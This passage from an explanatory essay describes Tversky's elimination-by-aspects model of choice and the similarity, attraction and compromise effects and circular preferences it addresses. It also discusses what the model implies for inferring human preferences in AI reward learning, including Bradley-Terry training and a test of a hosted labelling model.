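Cancelling ac, doubling, and then using the first equation reduces this to c > a, which contradicts the previous step. The same argument works for B.

For example, let a and b be 3, c be 1, ac and bc be 2, and ab be 0. Each camera then has an even chance against either of the others. When all three are offered, the two extremes each have probability 4/11 and the middle camera has 3/11. The middle camera is less likely to be chosen than either extreme because it resembles both, which is the similarity effect.

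This result depends heavily on the assumption about what the cameras share. The model could produce the compromise effect if the two extremes had a large aspect in common, but then it would be hard to say what "similar" meant, and the model's account of the similarity effect depends on that. The compromise effect is a narrower problem than the attraction effect because it need not violate regularity. The middle camera's probability of being chosen can fall from one half in a pair to, say, 0.4 in the set of three and still be the highest. Some other random utility models can produce the compromise effect.

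### Preferences that go in a circle

Elimination by aspects also rules out reliable cycles, in which a person usually takes x over y, y over z and z over x. Tversky had found apparent cycles in 1969, three years before he published the model. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with each step raising the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowering the prize by 25 cents. He screened 18 Harvard students for signs of circular preference and selected eight of them for the main experiment, in which they chose from every pair 20 times over five weeks.

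The first of the eight students chose the larger prize between 75 and 85 percent of the time in each of the four neighbouring pairs. Moderate transitivity, applied step by step, then requires this student to choose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one at least 75 percent of the time, but the student did so only 15 percent of the time. Another student explained choosing by prize between neighbouring gambles, because the small differences in probability hardly mattered, and by the chance of winning between distant ones. Elimination by aspects cannot account for this, since it tests each option separately against a feature and never considers how large the difference between two options is.

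Such cycles depend heavily on the gambles. When Tversky gave 36 other students a short version of the test, 13 showed the circular pattern, but only six did with a set whose probabilities were twice as far apart. Rieskamp and colleagues review other experiments, some of which found cycles in 7 to 14 percent of triples. Another found them in eight of 38 business managers, but not reliably. With many options, at most about a quarter of triples can be cyclic, so the percentages are larger than they look. Still, the reviewers concluded that reliable cycles occur only in unusual circumstances and that a theory usually doesn't need to account for them.

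Other researchers have also disputed whether the students Tversky tested had circular preferences. Tversky counted the results of five of the eight students as significant, but in 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in his statistical test, and only one remained significant after they corrected it. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, put the number at three using more accurate methods. They reanalysed his data together with four replications that used the same kind of gambles, and compared two explanations. In one, people ignore a difference in probability below some threshold and choose by the prize. In the other, they weigh the difference in probability against the difference in prize.

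For two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions, a model with circular preferences fitted both well and best. For about a fifth of all participants, the weighing model was significantly better than the threshold model. These results make it harder to dismiss the cycles as noise or as the result of a shortcut that skips small differences. But Tversky designed these gambles to produce cycles, so the reanalysis is weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

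### Models that keep the shifting attention

Psychologists who wanted to explain the attraction and compromise effects did not have to throw away the whole of Tversky's idea. Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed in 1993, keeps the random switching of attention between attributes. Instead of eliminating options, the person builds up a preference for each one over time:

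S_t(x) = m S_{t−1}(x) + U_t(x) − Σ c(x, y) S_{t−1}(y), where the sum runs over every other option y.

S_t(x) is the state of preference for x at moment t, and m sets how much of the previous state carries over. U_t(x) is the momentary value of x, which depends on the attribute the person is attending to. The last term represents competition between options, and c(x, y) is larger when x and y are more alike. The person chooses the first option whose state reaches a threshold.

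The competition explains the attraction effect. If the state of the inferior laptop D falls below zero, subtracting it raises the states of the others, and it raises B's most because B is the most similar to D. The theory also implies that the effect grows as people deliberate longer, which it did in several experiments.

Marius Usher and James McClelland's leaky competing accumulator, published in 2004, also combines shifts in attention with preferences that build up over time. It explains the attraction effect by loss aversion, the tendency to give a disadvantage more weight than an advantage of the same size. Loss aversion also favours a middle camera, because its disadvantages against either extreme are small, while each extreme has a large disadvantage against the other.

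Both theories can produce the similarity, attraction and compromise effects, but neither allows circular preferences. Rieskamp and colleagues, including Busemeyer, favour such theories when the choice set contains clearly inferior options. They also warn that a more complex model can fit the noise in one experiment and then predict the next one less accurately.

### What pooled choices cannot show

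The similarity effect was the main reason for adopting elimination by aspects, but it can also appear in a population whose members never shift their attention between attributes. Suppose half of all car buyers care mostly about comfort and buy a luxury car, and the other half care mostly about price and buy a cheap one. If a second cheap car enters the market, it takes buyers only from the first cheap car, and the luxury car keeps its half. Economists model this with the mixed logit, in which attribute weights differ between people but each person's weights stay fixed.

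Researchers can tell whether buyers have different fixed tastes or shifting attention from repeated choices by the same person, but not from market shares. A buyer with fixed tastes would keep choosing the same kind of car, while a buyer whose attention shifts would sometimes choose the other. The drug survey has the same weakness as market shares, because each man judged each pair only once. The aspects that Wickelmaier fitted may therefore describe how individual men think or groups of men who disagree.

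Pooling people's choices can create cycles too. If three people rank three options as xyz, yzx and zxy, two prefer x to y, two prefer y to z and two prefer z to x, though nobody has circular preferences. The cycles Tversky reported cannot have arisen this way, because he analysed each student's choices separately.

The attraction effect, by contrast, cannot arise just from pooling people with different tastes. If everyone's choices obey regularity, the pooled choices do too, whatever the mix of tastes. A real violation in pooled data therefore means that at least some individuals violate regularity, but it does not show how many. Castillo found large differences between people that were not visible in the overall result.

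## What changes when a machine infers preferences with this model?

Reward inference, or inferring someone's preferences from their choices, requires a model of how people choose. Programs usually use the Boltzmann-rational model. If the person instead chooses by elimination, a program using that model can get the order of their preferences wrong, however many choices it observes.

### The error of a Boltzmann-rational observer

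The listener chooses the original Beethoven recording over the Debussy with probability 0.55. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, the difference between two options' rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of their choice probabilities. An observer who sees only this pair infers that the Beethoven's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.201. When all three recordings are available, the listener chooses the original Beethoven with probability 0.286, the Debussy with probability 0.429 and the third recording with probability 0.286. An observer who sees these choices infers a difference of ln(0.286/0.429) = −0.405 and concludes that the listener prefers the Debussy. Any other positive β gives the same signs.

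Seeing both sets of options doesn't help the observer much. Suppose the observer sees equally many choices from each set and fits one reward per recording. With the Debussy's reward fixed at zero, the best fit gives the original Beethoven −0.05 and the new one −0.25. This ranks the Debussy highest and the new Beethoven below the original, although the listener treats the two Beethovens exactly alike. More data would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct them.

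AI developers mostly train reward models on pairwise comparisons, which avoids this reversal, but pairs can mislead too. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that Bradley-Terry training finds the rewards whose predictions are closest, on average, to the real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When no set of rewards fits exactly, the learned rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developer collected.

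The child with the pony and the two bicycles is an example. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards put the pony about halfway between the two bicycles, and the bell's estimated value is 1.52. The fitted model predicts that the child takes the bicycle with the bell over the pony 68 percent of the time, but the true figure is 50.5 percent. If the data contain only choices between a bicycle and the pony, the model fits perfectly and the bell's estimated value is 0.02. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than seventy, although the child's tastes are the same in both cases.

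A perfect fit doesn't prove that the data reflect real preferences either. Pukdee and colleagues showed that a Bradley-Terry model always fits if the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources, such as one program that writes good answers and another that writes bad ones. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first program is to write it than the second, whether or not any person would prefer that answer.

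### What elimination by aspects needs in exchange

An observer who uses elimination by aspects can explain both sets of choices with the same four weights, but needs to know which aspects each recording has. With that list, the observer can work out the weights from the choices. Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can set the weight of "by Debussy" to 45.

- The Debussy has probability 0.429 in the set of three, so all the aspects together weigh 105, and those of the two Beethoven recordings weigh 60.
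- The original Beethoven has probability 0.55 in the pair, so its aspects weigh 55. The other 5 must belong to the new recording's conductor.
- The two Beethoven recordings are equally likely to be chosen, so the original's conductor also weighs 5, which leaves 50 for "by Beethoven".

An observer using this model can infer the weight of the shared aspect from the change between the two sets, which the Boltzmann-rational observer could not explain. Pairs alone would not be enough. Each Beethoven would beat the Debussy 55 percent of the time and the two Beethovens would tie, but any shared weight from 0 to just under 55 would fit those results.

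The same reasoning works for any set of options. Multiplying out the model's formula gives, for each option x in a set A,

Σ w(a) [P(x; A_a) − P(x; A)] = 0,

where the sum runs over every aspect that at least one option has, and P(x; A_a) is zero if x lacks the aspect. Once the choice probabilities are known, these are linear equations in the weights. Kohli and Jedidi credit the discovery of this linear relationship to a 2003 paper by Batsell and colleagues.

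If every option shares an aspect, the bracket is zero and the choices don't reveal the aspect's weight. An assistant that has only watched someone choose among safe cars cannot infer how much safety matters to them, which is a problem once an unsafe car comes on the market. The Boltzmann-rational model has the same limitation, because a reward that all the options share cancels out.

Without a list of aspects, the unrestricted model has more weights than pairwise choices can determine. With n options it has 2ⁿ − 3 free weights (2ⁿ − 2, less one because the scale is arbitrary), while pairs provide n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. Three options have five free weights and three pairwise probabilities, and choices from the full set provide the missing two. Ten options have 1,021 free weights and 45 pairwise probabilities. A preference tree for ten options has at most 17 free weights, but even enough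 probabilities may not determine the weights. The three recordings form a tree with three free weights, yet their three pairwise probabilities do not determine the weight shared by the two Beethovens, because those two tie.

A nested logit model can also resolve the conflict. If it puts the Beethoven recordings in one group and the random parts of their utilities are very highly correlated, it infers a difference of 0.201 from both sets of choices. An observer using this model assumes that the listener maximizes utility without eliminating options, but also has to know in advance which recordings belong together.

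### Learning the aspects from choices

Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen (2006), in *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features*, tried to learn the aspects and their weights together. They started from a prior probability distribution called the Indian buffet process, in which the options are like diners and the aspects are like dishes. Each diner takes a dish with a probability that grows with the number of earlier diners who took it, and then tries a random number of new dishes. The prior favours a small number of aspects but sets no upper limit. They then used a sampling algorithm to search for lists of aspects and weights that make the observed choices likely. The model also includes a 1 percent chance that the person wasn't paying attention and chose at random.

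The first test simulated choices among four trips, to Paris or Rome, each with or without a small bonus. From 100 choices per pair, the algorithm inferred that the two Paris trips shared an aspect, as did the two Rome trips. But it represented the bonus as two separate aspects of similar weight instead of one shared aspect. Both representations give the same choice probabilities, so no amount of data from these trips could have corrected the error.

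The second test used the 1971 experiment in which people said which of two celebrities they would rather talk to. The nine celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars, which makes 36 pairs. Görür and colleagues left out one pair at a time and predicted it from the rest. The average prediction error was 17.57 for a model that always guessed 50 percent, 4.66 for Luce's rule, 3.95 for a hand-built tree with an aspect for each profession, and 3.92 for the learned aspects. Knowing the choice frequencies exactly would have given an error of 2.89. Luce's rule therefore achieved 88 percent of the possible improvement over guessing, and elimination by aspects raised this to 93 percent.

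The learned aspects did as well as the hand-built ones but were different. The algorithm used between 30 and 50 of them on average, and the three professions were not visible among them. This was acceptable to Görür and colleagues, who wanted to predict choices rather than find the "true" features, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a person cares about. A learned aspect has no name, so we cannot tell whether a tenth celebrity has it without first collecting choices that involve that celebrity.

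One remedy is to give the algorithm information about which options are related. In *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process*, Miller, Griffiths and Jordan (2008) changed the prior so that options close together on a known tree tend to share aspects, and reported that this improved a model of human choice. This change requires some of the prior knowledge that the original method was supposed to do without.

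### Other replacements for the Boltzmann-rational model

Debreu's problem arises in robotics when the options are paths that a robot or person could take, because the Boltzmann-rational model counts nearly identical paths as separate options. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) proposed dividing the exponential of each path's reward by a measure of how many similar paths there are. They adapted this from a rule by Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer in which a person picks one attribute at random and then picks among the options that have it. That rule resembles elimination by aspects stopped after the first step.

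In a test on people recruited online, 47.5 percent went left when there was one good route on each side. A separate group of 37 people had two extra routes on the right, and 41 percent of them went left. The Boltzmann-rational model predicted 23 percent for this group, which is clearly wrong. LESS predicted 47.5 percent, which is within the range of chance for such a small group. Elimination by aspects would give exactly 41 percent if the routes on the right shared about 85 percent of their weight, but that figure is chosen to fit, so the match is no evidence for the model.

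Bobu and colleagues also tested whether a better model of choice leads to better inference. In simulations, LESS recovered the true reward better than the Boltzmann-rational model when the simulated people chose according to LESS, and worse when they chose according to the Boltzmann-rational model. A more sophisticated model therefore helps only if it is closer to how people actually choose. In another test, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Nobody knew their true rewards, so the researchers measured how much the inferred rewards varied with the sample of alternative paths that the program considered. LESS was usually more consistent when inferring from one demonstration at a time, at least for small samples, but less consistent when inferring from all 12 people's demonstrations together.

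Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to learn the shortcuts people use. Their model first transforms each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and then adds up the results to compare two options. They fitted it separately to each of 55 people who had decided which of two patients should get a kidney. It predicted 90 percent of held-out choices in both studies, while ordinary logistic regression predicted 90 and 89 percent.

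The gain was mostly insight into how participants chose. One participant treated any number of dependents above zero as nearly the same, and considered the years of life gained only if the patient had no dependents. These thresholds look a lot like aspects. But the model gives each patient a single score and bases the choice on the difference between scores, so it implies strong stochastic transitivity and could not describe the child with the pony. To extend it beyond pairs, Cousins and colleagues use Luce's choice axiom, which brings back the problem of the three recordings.

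### Is a weight a value?

An aspect's weight determines how likely a person is to consider it first. They may do so because they care about it or because it is easy to notice. Suppose two people often start with "has a balcony" when choosing a flat, one because they love sitting outside and the other because the website lists balconies at the top of the page. They could make identical choices on that website and so have identical weights, but an assistant that finds flats for them should treat them differently.

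Even if the weights reflect only what people care about, it is unclear what a machine should do with them. It could add up the weights of each option's aspects and recommend the option with the highest total. This gives the original Beethoven 55 and the Debussy 45 whatever else is available, so the reversal disappears. But in Tversky's model, a person who starts with "has a balcony" rejects every flat without one, however cheap it is. The weight measures how often this happens, not how much rent a balcony is worth, so the total doesn't measure how much better one flat is than another.

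The Boltzmann-rational model also does not separate value from attention, since anything that makes people choose an option more often raises its estimated reward. Separating them requires evidence beyond the choices used to fit the model. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues had such evidence in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (NeurIPS 2024). Their model assumes that people have stable preferences but only a noisy sense of how good each option is. It also assumes that they compare the options feature by feature, with occasional mistakes, and choose whichever seems best given both kinds of information. An inferior option can then make a similar but better one look good, which produces the attraction effect.

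De Peuter and colleagues used four sets of human data, one of which contained choices about which of two voting districts was more compact. The people who collected those choices had also asked small groups to rank the districts in six larger sets. De Peuter and colleagues inferred preferences from the choices and compared them with these rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

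| Model | Prediction error on new choices | Agreement with rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 3,432 | 0.162 |
| People compare only the features that vary most | 3,432 | 0.217 |
| Feature weights shift with the options on offer | 3,305 | 0.286 |
| Noisy comparisons | 3,371 | 0.622 |
| Noisy comparisons and shifting weights | 3,276 | 0.525 |

The noisy-comparison model predicted choices less than 2 percent better than Bradley-Terry, but the preferences it inferred agreed with the rankings almost four times as well. The model with shifting weights predicted choices better than the noisy-comparison model, but its inferred preferences agreed with the rankings less than half as well. So the model that best predicts people's choices may not best recover their preferences. The test was small, with only six rankings, and De Peuter and colleagues say they had to add assumptions about plausible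 noise levels to get preferences that matched. They did not include elimination by aspects in the comparison.

Cousins and colleagues also point out that people sometimes choose in ways they would not defend, so a developer has to decide whether a machine should copy how people actually choose or how they would like to choose. Tversky offered elimination by aspects as a description of how people actually choose, and a good fit to their choices would not make it a guide to how they would like to choose.

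### When the chooser is a machine

Some of the comparisons developers use for training come from AI systems instead of people, so it also matters how machines respond to extra options. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of possible labels and returns a probability for each label. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data from about 300,000 calls to the model.

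In one experiment, Jev first chose between the right label for a customer's message and the most tempting wrong one. The researchers then added a paraphrase of the wrong label. This repeats Debreu's example, with the wrong label in place of Beethoven. The table gives average probabilities over 547 messages on which Jev was not already nearly certain.

| Label | Before | After | Luce's rule | Elimination by aspects |
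|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.656 | 0.640 | about 0.49 | 0.656 |
| Wrong and its paraphrase together | 0.344 | 0.360 | about 0.51 | 0.344 |
| Paraphrase's part of that total | none | about a third | half | half |

The right label kept almost all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts for an exact duplicate. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, rather than the predicted half. An aspect that belonged only to the original wording could explain the uneven split.

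Another result is harder to reconcile with the model. Adding an unrelated label, which received at most 0.1 percent of the probability, still changed the odds between the first two by about a fifth in a typical case, sometimes up and sometimes down. Under both elimination by aspects and Luce's rule, a label that shares nothing with the other two leaves the odds between them unchanged. When Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the other labels no longer had any noticeable effect, but Jev picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often.

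The experiment tested a machine, so it isn't evidence about people. Jev was also judging which label was correct rather than which it preferred, and two labels that mean the same thing should share their probability on any sensible view. The experiment does show that a developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model to such a system's answers could get different rewards from different lists of options, as with the listener.
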